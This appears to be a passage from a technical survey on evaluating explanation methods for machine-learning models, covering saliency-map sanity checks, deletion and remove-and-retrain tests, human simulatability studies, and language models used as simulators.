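Learned attention weights, for example, clearly beat uniform ones on the diabetes task, so they contributed to performance. But *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) concluded that attention does not work as an explanation, after testing whether attention-based explanations improved human participants' understanding of a model.

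A model can tie with the placebo and still be readable. People can follow the seven-line stroke list from start to finish even if a list of meaningless rules would predict strokes just as well. A tie would mean only that the list's accuracy is not evidence that its rules capture something real about strokes.

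## Sanity checks for saliency maps

A sanity check scrambles the model and tests whether the explanation changes, whereas a placebo control replaces the readable part of a method and tests whether accuracy falls. Researchers developed sanity checks mainly for saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to the model's output.

### How the maps work

The simplest saliency map is a gradient. For an image *x* and the network's score *S* for one class:

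map(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

In a gradient saliency map, the value at each pixel is how fast the model's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. If a model took two pixels as input and computed *S* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, the map would be (3, −2). On photographs these maps look noisy, so researchers have invented many variants.

Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient at ReLUs, the units in most image networks that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The ordinary gradient travels back only through active units. Guided backpropagation also discards any negative gradient at a ReLU. Suppose a pixel feeds two active units, and brightening it raises the score by 2 through one unit and lowers it by 5 through the other. The true gradient is −3, but guided backpropagation gives +2. Its maps are much sharper than plain gradient maps.

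Grad-CAM works with the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are coarse grids that record where the network found each learned pattern. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the score across that grid, adds them up and keeps the positive part:

*α*ₖ = average of ∂*S*/∂*A*ₖ over all positions

map = max(0, *α*₁*A*₁ + … + *α*ₙ*A*ₙ)

The result is a smooth blob rather than a detailed drawing. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this blob by the guided backpropagation map to add detail.

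A saliency method could draw a crisp outline of a bird from the photograph alone, whatever the network does. Readers who see such a map tend to conclude that the network found the bird and based its answer on it, because the map highlights what a person would point to. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) give a medical example in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They applied guided backpropagation to an X-ray twice, first using a network trained to estimate a child's age from bones and then using the same network with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

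### Randomizing weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. The first randomizes the network's weights in stages, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 stages. After each stage, they recomputed the map for the same image and compared it with the original map. Since the weights hold everything the network has learned, a map that stays the same can't reflect what it learned.

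The second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network on them. The network can memorize the shuffled labels (the paper's network reached over 95% accuracy on the training data), but it does no better than chance on new images. If the map for a handwritten zero looks the same for this network as for a properly trained one, the map doesn't reflect the real relationship between images and labels.

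"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured the similarity between maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations between pixel values, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third was SSIM, which compares the local structure of two images, and the fourth was a correlation between the maps' edge directions. All four were near zero for gradient maps compared with random noise.

| Method | After randomizing weights | After shuffling labels | Verdict |
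|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes substantially | Changes substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, becoming more disconnected | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but still marks most of the digit | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signs change at once, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the digit stays visible | Mixed |

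Guided Grad-CAM also failed. The two methods with mixed results both multiply a gradient by the input. Integrated gradients first averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the real one. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so multiplying them by any gradient gives zero, and the digit shows up in the saliency map even if the gradient is random.

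The results depended on the similarity measure from the start. Measured by SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Integrated gradients passes or fails depending on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions.

### Why guided backpropagation draws edges

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) shows mathematically why guided backpropagation can produce a clear picture from a network with random weights. A convolutional network scans an image with small filters, each of which responds to patches of pixels that are similar enough to it. In a random network the filters vary widely, but those that respond to a given patch all resemble it slightly, so their average looks like the patch.

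Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded, and because it discards negative gradients, it adds them all with positive weights. Doing this for every patch approximately rebuilds the photograph:

guided map(*x*) ≈ *x*

The ordinary gradient also keeps the negative weights. In a random network, negative weights are as common as positive ones, so the filters cancel out and leave noise.

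The filters' small size matters because averaging can recover a patch of 27 numbers far more easily than a whole photograph. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters produced a clearer picture than a random network with 70,000 units that each took the entire image as input.

The theorem covers random networks, and the argument for trained ones is looser. The first filters of a trained network mostly respond to edges, so uniform patches such as sky produce no response and drop out of the map, leaving a partial copy of the photograph made up largely of its edges. Nie and colleagues also altered a photo of a panda imperceptibly so that a trained network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map hardly changed, so it looked like an equally good explanation for both labels.

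### Disputes over the tests

A map might also stay the same after randomization because it was right both times. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. Even a random network may respond mainly to the digit, so a good method could reasonably mark it both times. ImageNet photos, which often have one object in the middle, may have the same problem.

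They therefore designed tasks where the trained and random networks should use different parts of the image. In one task, each image showed a photo from one group of classes (such as an espresso) beside a photo from another group (such as a baboon), and only the first group determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted only the espresso for a network trained on this task, but highlighted both photos for a random network, so guided backpropagation passed the sanity check.

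The evidence consists mainly of example maps, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation sometimes depends on the model. It is also compatible with the theory. Nie and colleagues found that the trained convolutional layers control which patches appear in the map, and training on the paired photos may have taught those layers to filter out baboons. A method can depend on the model in one task and barely do so in another, so researchers should run the check on their own task. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on how researchers draw the random weights.

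*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) raised two further problems, one of which is that noise gets excellent scores. SSIM depends on how two maps vary together, and two unrelated patterns of noise don't. A method can therefore improve its score by adding noise, which may partly explain why speckled gradient maps score so well.

The other problem is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network intact. The lower layers still respond strongly to a fish's outline and weakly to the grass behind it, and the randomized layers above them receive only those signals. Binder and colleagues proved that the strong signals will probably still dominate. If one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another of the same size, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more to a randomized unit whose input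 from the stronger group is positive. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomized single layers of one such network, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. Since randomization changes the network only partly, a faithful map should also change only partly.

Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how quickly the network lost confidence. The randomization test and the blurring test can therefore rank methods in opposite orders. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomization only as a yes-or-no test of whether a map changes at all, not to rank methods. The blurring result doesn't show that guided backpropagation's maps are faithful, since a general-purpose edge detector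 might also do well if networks rely heavily on edges.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test instead. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the speckle. The gradient methods then looked worse, and the largest gap between methods shrank slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other version randomizes the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

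score = (disorder after − disorder before) / disorder before

Disorder here is the entropy of the map's values, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many levels. This version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient methods, reversing the original result. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so every method passed the yes-or-no test.

The repaired tests aren't clearly reliable either. Hedström and colleagues scored the tests on whether their results stayed stable under trivial disturbances and changed under serious ones. One of the new versions did best in all 16 settings, sometimes by a tiny margin, but all the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74 out of 1. In some settings, random maps still ranked above real methods.

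In recent work, the result of the test can still depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that the maps of a medical image classifier kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomization, which suggests failure, while the overlap between the top 10% of locations fell to 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps with positive values. For example, the maps (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a similarity of 0.99, although they rank the pixels in opposite orders. Some authors have become more cautious about the test, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a complementary diagnostic because of its known shortcomings.

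### Deleting pixels

Deletion tests are meant to show whether a map marks the right pixels, which randomization tests can't show. They remove the pixels that the map ranks highest, usually by painting them grey or black, and measure how far the network's accuracy or confidence falls. If the pixels mattered, it should fall quickly. Insertion tests start from a blank or blurred image and add the highest-ranked pixels back.

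The flaw is that a photograph full of grey holes looks like nothing in the training data. The network may fail because it lost useful information or because the holes confuse it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be by removing pixels at random from ImageNet photos:

| Images | Network | Accuracy |
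|---|---|---|
| Complete | Trained on complete images | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels removed | Trained on complete images | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels removed | Retrained on images with 90% removed | 63.53% |

The remaining tenth of the pixels held enough information for 63.53% accuracy, so most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the images being unfamiliar. In an ordinary deletion test, the whole drop would have counted as evidence that the random pixels were important.

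*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists other choices that affect results: the size of the removed patches, what replaces them, and whether researchers track confidence in the predicted class or the true one. Readers have little basis for judging a single deletion score reported without these details.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called "remove and retrain". They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average color, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the maps identified the most informative pixels, even the new networks should do badly.

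They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the uninformative features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the useless ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

They then tested 18 versions of saliency methods on three image datasets, training five networks for each condition. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than choosing which pixels to remove at random. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single map. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance, did far better than random.

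This result is about the information in the images and only indirectly about the original network. For the classifier that identified wolves by the snow, a faithful map would mark the snow. With the snow removed, a retrained network could learn to recognize the animal and be just as accurate, so the faithful map would score badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model and that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy. A large drop is therefore better evidence than no drop.

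*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports that the holes themselves can reveal the answer, which is a more serious problem. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the researchers remove it and leave a grey hole in the same place. The retrained network can use the hole's position to stay accurate, so the good map gets a bad score.

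They expressed this in terms of mutual information *I*, where the mask is the pattern of removed pixels:

*I*(altered image; class) = *I*(altered image; class, given the mask) + *I*(mask; class) − *I*(mask; class, given the altered image)

The test should measure the first term on the right. The second term is the information in the shape of the holes, which the third term can cancel out. But if every hole has the same flat color, a network can work out the mask from the altered image, so the third term is zero and doesn't cancel the second.

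On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos in ten classes, a network that saw only the masks and no pixel values reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete photos.

Rong and colleagues then filled each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors plus a little noise, which makes the holes much harder to detect. This changed the ranking of four versions of integrated gradients on CIFAR-10. The SmoothGrad version ranked last with flat grey holes and first with the new filling, while VarGrad fell from second to last. Hooker and colleagues' ranking of these methods may therefore be partly due to leakage. Hooker and colleagues did not use CIFAR-10, but both teams used the Food-101 photo dataset, and Rong and colleagues report that their results on it support their CIFAR-10 results.

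The new filling also made the test more consistent. Removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first should favor the same methods, but the two resulting rankings of methods had a correlation of −0.01 when the holes were filled with a uniform color. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining made little difference to the rankings once the holes were harder to see, so researchers can skip it and cut computing time by about 99%.

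*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant that trains one network on images with randomly hidden pixels, so the network is trained on images with missing pixels whose positions carry no information. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) examines a problem separate from mask leakage by measuring the effect of blurring the maps before the test. Blurring can't add information about the network, so it doesn't make a method more faithful even when it improves the score.

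### Dependence, ranking and usefulness

Papers often conflate whether a saliency map depends on the model, whether it ranks the features correctly, and whether it helps a person. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) finds that its maps change when the model's weights are randomized, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test supports the claim that the maps depend on the model, but it doesn't show that they rank the features correctly.

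A saliency method can pass the randomization test even if it ranks pixels in the wrong order. If we reverse the ranking in a map that passes, so that the most important pixel becomes the least important, and do the same to the map from the randomized network, the rank correlation between the two maps does not change. The reversed method therefore passes with the same score, but if the original ranking was right, the reversed one is completely wrong. A deletion test with suitable filling would distinguish the two rankings.

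A saliency map that ranks pixels correctly isn't guaranteed to be usable. It might correctly spread its weight over thousands of scattered pixels and tell a radiologist nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly argues that a method can pass the randomization tests and still be uninformative for later tasks. User studies are needed to test whether a map helps people. Randomized networks are also a useful control for other kinds of explanation, including sparse autoencoder features.

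### Overlap with human outlines

Many papers instead report how much a map overlaps with a human-drawn box or outline. This measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the person who drew the outline knew nothing about how the network works. The score can also rise because the classifier improved. Suppose a perfectly faithful method explains 100 photos of wolves. The old classifier relies on the animal in 60 photos and on the snow in 40, so the map falls on the animal 60% of the time. A better classifier relies on the animal in 90 photos, so the score rises to 90% even though the saliency method hasn't changed. A paper that introduced both the better classifier and a new kind of map could easily credit the map with the 30-point gain.

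An unfaithful method can also score well. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a method that always marks the center would often hit the box without using any information from the network. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that papers on detecting fake images typically show a few maps as illustrations, which leaves readers unable to tell whether a map is informative or the method just tends to mark certain positions. Authors should at least report the score of a fixed blob in the center.

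*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, checked one test of saliency maps against another. SmoothGrad's maps pointed to the diseased spots on leaves more often than Grad-CAM's. But after the researchers randomized the final classifier layer, SmoothGrad's maps still correlated at 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. The study concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map and advises interpreting its better pointing score with that in mind. Given Binder and colleagues' objections, the correlations alone don't prove that Grad-CAM is more faithful, but they are a good reason not to choose SmoothGrad for its pointing score.

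Overlap can be evidence of faithfulness when researchers know which region the network must be using. In Yona and Greenfeld's paired photos, a network could do well only by using the espresso and ignoring the baboon, so a map that marked the espresso was probably right. In an ordinary photo of a wolf in snow, a network could do well by using the snow instead of the wolf, so a map that marks the wolf could be wrong.

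### Reading a set of results

Imagine a paper that presents a new classifier for pneumonia on chest X-rays along with a new saliency method. The abstract says that overlap with radiologists' outlines rose from 50% to 62%, "showing doctors the true evidence for each diagnosis". The appendix contains these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Old classifier 84%, new classifier 88% |
| Overlap, old classifier | Grad-CAM 50%, new maps 51% |
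| Overlap, new classifier | Grad-CAM 60%, new maps 62% |
| Correlation of new maps with the originals after randomizing all weights | 0.10 |
| Correlation of new maps with the originals after shuffling labels | 0.14 |
| New classifier's accuracy after removing a fifth of the image, with hard-to-detect filling | Grad-CAM's top regions 70%, new maps' top regions 79%, random regions of similar shape 80% |
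| Study with doctors | None |

The new classifier is more accurate and accounts for most of the gain in overlap. With Grad-CAM unchanged, switching classifiers raises the overlap by 10 points, while switching to the new maps adds only one or two points.

The low correlations suggest that the new maps depend on the model. Noise could also produce low correlations, but it would not overlap with the outlines more than Grad-CAM does. The deletion results are much worse for the new method, because removing the regions it ranks highest hurts the classifier barely more than removing random ones. Removing Grad-CAM's top regions lowers the classifier's performance by 18 points, so the classifier relies on some regions more than others, and the new maps mostly miss them. The weak deletion results therefore cannot be fully explained by redundant information in the X-rays, which would make the loss of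 any one region less harmful.

A hospital choosing between the two methods should therefore prefer Grad-CAM, despite its slightly lower overlap with the radiologists' outlines. There is no evidence that either method helps doctors, and the new maps could do harm if their closer match to the outlines makes doctors more willing to accept a wrong diagnosis.

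## Testing whether explanations let people predict a model

Unlike sanity checks and deletion tests, a simulatability test involves people and measures whether they have learned something about the model. Participants study the model, then predict its outputs on new inputs, and researchers check whether explanations improve those predictions.

### How the test works

The usual version has three steps:

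1. In a learning phase, participants see inputs together with the model's outputs. One group also sees an explanation of each output.
2. In a test phase, both groups see new inputs without explanations and predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct.
3. Researchers compare how often each group predicts the model correctly.

benefit = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

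Suppose a classifier labels any animal in snow a wolf. Participants who see only photos and outputs may think its mistakes are random. Those who also see maps highlighting the snow may notice the rule and predict "wolf" for the next husky in snow. Predicting this wrong answer is good evidence that they learned something about the classifier and aren't just recognizing dogs.

This kind of test is called forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered input. For example, a doctor might read that the hospital network predicted a patient's return mainly because the patient lives alone, then predict the network's output if the same patient lived with a daughter.

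Success in either test is evidence that the explanations help people predict the model, but not that they are faithful. Rudin's recidivism rule, for example, could improve people's predictions while misdescribing how the model works.

### Why researchers over-sample the model's mistakes

People can often predict an accurate model's outputs by solving the task themselves. Suppose participants can tell cats from dogs perfectly, and a classifier that is right on 95% of photos replaces one that is right on 80%. Participants who always name the true animal will match the old classifier 80% of the time and the new one 95%. Simulatability seems to have risen by 15 percentage points, although nobody has learned anything about either classifier. A paper that reported this rise as an interpretability gain would be mistaking higher accuracy for better understanding.

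Researchers can avoid this by choosing test items so that the model is wrong on half of them. Someone who always gives the true answer then gets the same score for both classifiers:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Comparing groups with and without explanations on the same model also removes the effect of its accuracy. Over-sampling the model's mistakes is still useful, because if people without explanations already score 95%, explanations can add at most 5 points. But the score then no longer estimates how often people would correctly predict the model's output in ordinary use, where mistakes are rarer.

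### Five explanation methods

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, combined these precautions in a study of 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. The students made 2,166 predictions about neural networks for two tasks: judging whether a movie review was positive, and predicting from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student tested one of five methods, and some returned to test another:

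- LIME lists the words or variables that mattered most near one input, with a weight for each.
- Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the same output whenever it applies.
- The prototype method shows a similar known case.
- The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that would reverse the output.
- The composite method combines the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted outputs for altered inputs before and after reading explanations of the originals. Correct and incorrect outputs were equally common, and half of the alterations changed the model's output.

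The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns group the responses by task, and the last two group the same responses by type of test.

| Method | Movie reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
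| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME on the income data and the prototype method in the counterfactual test produced statistically significant results. Even these are tentative, because with 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would be significant by chance if no method worked. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed moderate benefits.

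In one case, the network rated a review as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. When "teary" replaced "bittersweet" in the review, the output became negative. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave students no basis for predicting the change.

Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. On the income data, they gave the composite method an average of 5.1, second only to LIME's 5.4, but it raised their prediction accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Across all methods, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. For movie reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This range is consistent with a modest link, but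 it gives researchers little reason to replace a prediction test with a questionnaire.

### Simple models with visible formulas

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues kept performance constant and changed only how they presented the model. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. Some participants saw a model with two features and others saw one with eight, and the formula was either visible or hidden. The two models were almost equally accurate and gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments in the study, so any difference in how well people predicted the models' outputs had to come from the presentation.

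Participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment before seeing its answer. The 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* gives their average errors in the first experiment:

| Model | Formula visible | Formula hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | $132,000 | $206,000 |
| Eight features | $261,000 | $239,000 |

People were best at predicting the two-feature model with a visible formula, as the researchers expected, but worst at predicting the eight-feature model with a visible formula. A formula therefore seems to help only if it is short enough to use. A second experiment, with prices reduced to a tenth, produced the same ranking.

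Even the best group missed by about 11% of the average price. The two-feature formula was simple enough to compute by hand, and doing so would have given an almost exact answer, so many participants probably estimated instead.

Being able to predict a model also didn't help people catch its large mistakes. The researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom, so their predicted prices were far too high. Participants who could see a model's formula corrected the price less than those who couldn't.

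Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula distracted people from the strange layout. In the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. A good simulatability score therefore doesn't guarantee that people will make better decisions with a model, so decision quality needs a separate test.

### Saliency maps on three tasks

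Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six kinds of saliency map with 1,150 online participants. They used three image classifiers:

- The first told huskies from wolves by relying on the background.
- The second sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape.
- The third was a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

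Half of the husky and fox photos were ones the classifier got wrong. The researchers saw no need for this precaution with the leaves, because few participants would know the right answer.

Each participant saw one kind of map or none. Colin and colleagues used separate groups because Hase and Bansal's students had always made predictions without explanations first, so some of their improvement could have come from practice. In each of three rounds, participants studied five examples and then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without maps. They could look back at the examples, so their predictions depended less on memory.

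Another group received placebo maps, which marked eye-catching parts of the photo without using the classifier. The table gives each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps, so a score above 1 means the maps helped.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
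| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (hiding parts of the image) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

On huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from about 62% to 82%. The placebo didn't help, so the benefit came from information about the classifier, not from having something extra to look at. But on foxes, no map helped, and Grad-CAM had the lowest score of any method. A paper that tested people only on huskies and wolves would mislead readers about how useful Grad-CAM is in general. SmoothGrad was the only method with a statistically significant benefit on two tasks.

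The researchers also gave each method a faithfulness score based on deleting the pixels it ranked highest. These scores did not predict which maps would help people, and the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful on the two tasks where maps helped. Given the problems with deletion tests, this may be partly because the scores measured faithfulness poorly.

Maps may have failed on the fox task because they show which parts of an image influenced the classifier but not what about those parts mattered. If a map marks the ears of both species, participants still can't tell whether the classifier responds to the ears' size, shape or color. Consistent with this, Colin and colleagues found that maps were less useful when the regions they marked looked similar in both classes, but the evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

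*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies. Explanations generally improved people's sense of understanding, but had mixed effects on objective measures such as forward simulation. This is a good reason to distrust a paper that reports only that participants felt they understood the model.

### Language models that explain themselves

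Several recent studies use counterfactual tests on language models that explain their own answers. For example, a model might reject a loan application and give a missed payment as the reason. If it also rejects the same application without the missed payment, the explanation would mislead anyone who used it to predict that decision. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) found that models' explanations often do not match their behavior on altered inputs.

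*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes later work of this kind. Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) extended the test to longer generated text and found that explanations helped more on tasks that require skill than on tasks that require knowledge. Hong and Roth (2026) found that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, helped much more in predicting its behavior than a verbal list of the most important words.

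### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation in words often includes the model's output. If participants see "the reviewer loved the acting, so this is positive" while predicting the output for that review, they can answer "positive" without learning anything about the model. LIME has the same problem, because it displays the model's predicted probability. This is why Hase and Bansal, like Colin and colleagues, tested forward simulation on inputs without explanations.

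Not every method paper takes this precaution. *Proto-lm* (2023), which presents a text classifier meant to be interpretable by design, measured how often annotators could reproduce the classifier's decisions. In one condition, annotators saw the decision along with an explanation, so they could have scored high simply by copying it.

Researchers sometimes need to test explanations on the inputs they explain, especially when each explanation applies to only one case. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a metric for this purpose. It measures how much explanations help an observer predict a model's output, while controlling for how often they leak that output.

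A simple way to control for leakage is to check whether someone who sees only the explanation, without the input, can tell what the output was. Researchers can then calculate the benefit separately for explanations that leak and those that don't. Here is an invented example with 100 explanations:

| Explanations | Number | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with them | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
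| Leak the output | 80 | 60% | 100% | 40 points |
| Do not leak the output | 20 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

Explanations that don't leak gave no benefit. The average benefit is still 32 points across all explanations, and 20 points when the two groups get equal weight, because the leaking explanations raise both averages. Authors should therefore report the benefit for each group, not only an average.

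### Language models as simulators

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model do the predicting. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi et al., 2025) used this approach to compare concept-based explanation methods. These methods look for directions in a classifier's internal activations and describe each one, for example by listing the words that activate it most. The classifiers identified professions from biographies, opinions from movie reviews and emotions from tweets.

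The simulator, usually GPT-4o-mini, first received a description of the task. In most versions, it then received examples of the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations. Finally, it predicted the classifier's outputs for new texts. The team ran 24,560 settings for about $7.

Non-negative matrix factorization, which represents activations as sums of parts, ranked first. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis came next. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition ranked below having no explanation. Two Gemini models gave similar rankings on a smaller set of experiments.

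But explanations made no detectable difference when the simulator could see the real class names. They clearly helped only after the researchers replaced names such as "Surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". The ConSim team suspected that GPT-4o-mini was ignoring the concepts and solving the task directly. They also warned that nobody had shown that people would rank the methods the same way.

### When the simulator solves the task itself

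Poché and colleagues investigated this suspicion in 2026 by repeating the experiments with six text datasets and four smaller open language models as simulators (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B). They tested concepts, scores for individual words and written reasons as explanations. The methods ranked in broadly the same order as before, but the benefits were small. Llama usually did worse with explanations. For the other three simulators, concept explanations generally added one to three percentage points. Word scores helped significantly only with Qwen, and written reasons didn't reliably help any simulator.

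The most revealing result came from a prompt that contained only the task description and class names. The simulator saw no explanations and none of the classifier's outputs, yet it scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so the score has two equal parts:

score = 0.5 × *c* + 0.5 × *e*

Here *c* is the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator matched, and *e* is the share of its errors that the simulator matched. A simulator that always gives the true label has *c* = 1 and *e* = 0, so it scores 0.5. To reach 0.7 even with *c* = 1, it needs:

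*e* = (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4

The simulator must therefore have matched at least 40% of the errors. If it matched only 90% of the correct outputs, it must have matched half the errors.

The simulator could predict mistakes by a classifier it had never seen, probably because the two make some of the same mistakes. For example, both could mistake a surgeon for a professor if the biography dwells on teaching and publications. Over-sampling the classifier's errors prevents a simulator that solves the task perfectly from scoring well, but a simulator that tends to err on the same examples as the classifier can still do so. A score well above 0.5 therefore does not show that explanations taught the simulator anything.

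On the IMDB movie reviews, the simulators were more clearly labeling the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. With only the task description and class names, they gave the true label more than 90% of the time. They agreed with the classifier on only 45–53% of reviews, about what anyone would score by just solving the task.

Poché and colleagues found other signs that the explanations had little influence:

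- Across different prompts, with and without explanations, the simulators gave the same answer 77–90% of the time.
- For dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another offered "Professor" and "Faculty" as signs *against* the class. Both methods had an average score of 0.712.
- Telling the simulator to reproduce another classifier's outputs, even when it disagreed, generally lowered its score.

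The simulators may still have made some use of the explanations. Explanations helped most on a dataset of emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly is hard. This fits the idea that the simulators mainly solved the task themselves and used explanations when that was difficult. All four simulators were small and worked without extended reasoning. A stronger model might use explanations better, but it would probably also be better at solving the task without them.

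### Why hiding the class names didn't fix the test

Replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0" is meant to stop the simulator from relying on prior knowledge about surgeons. However, the simulator must then also infer what Class_0 means. Any explanation that helps with this will raise the score, even if it contains no other information about the classifier.

Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately empty explanation that gave each class a single concept, its own name. When the real names were visible, the explanation listed "surgeon" as the concept for the class "surgeon", and the score differed by only 0.2 points from the score with no explanation. When the names were hidden, it listed "surgeon" as the concept for Class_0, which revealed the class's name and let the simulator classify biographies as usual.

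In the test with hidden names, this empty explanation scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation and 2.2 points higher than the best real method, a sparse autoencoder. Part of any real method's gain in this test may therefore come from hinting at the class names. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because concepts such as "Dentistry" and "teeth" reveal the label almost as clearly as "dentist" does.

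Here the explanations leak the class names during the learning phase, and keeping explanations out of the test phase doesn't prevent that. This is different from the leakage inside concept bottleneck models.

Poché and colleagues recommend that researchers who use language models as simulators:

- over-sample the classifier's errors
- include an empty explanation that reveals the labels, and check that real methods beat it
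- use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report their results separately
- repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance
- choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows

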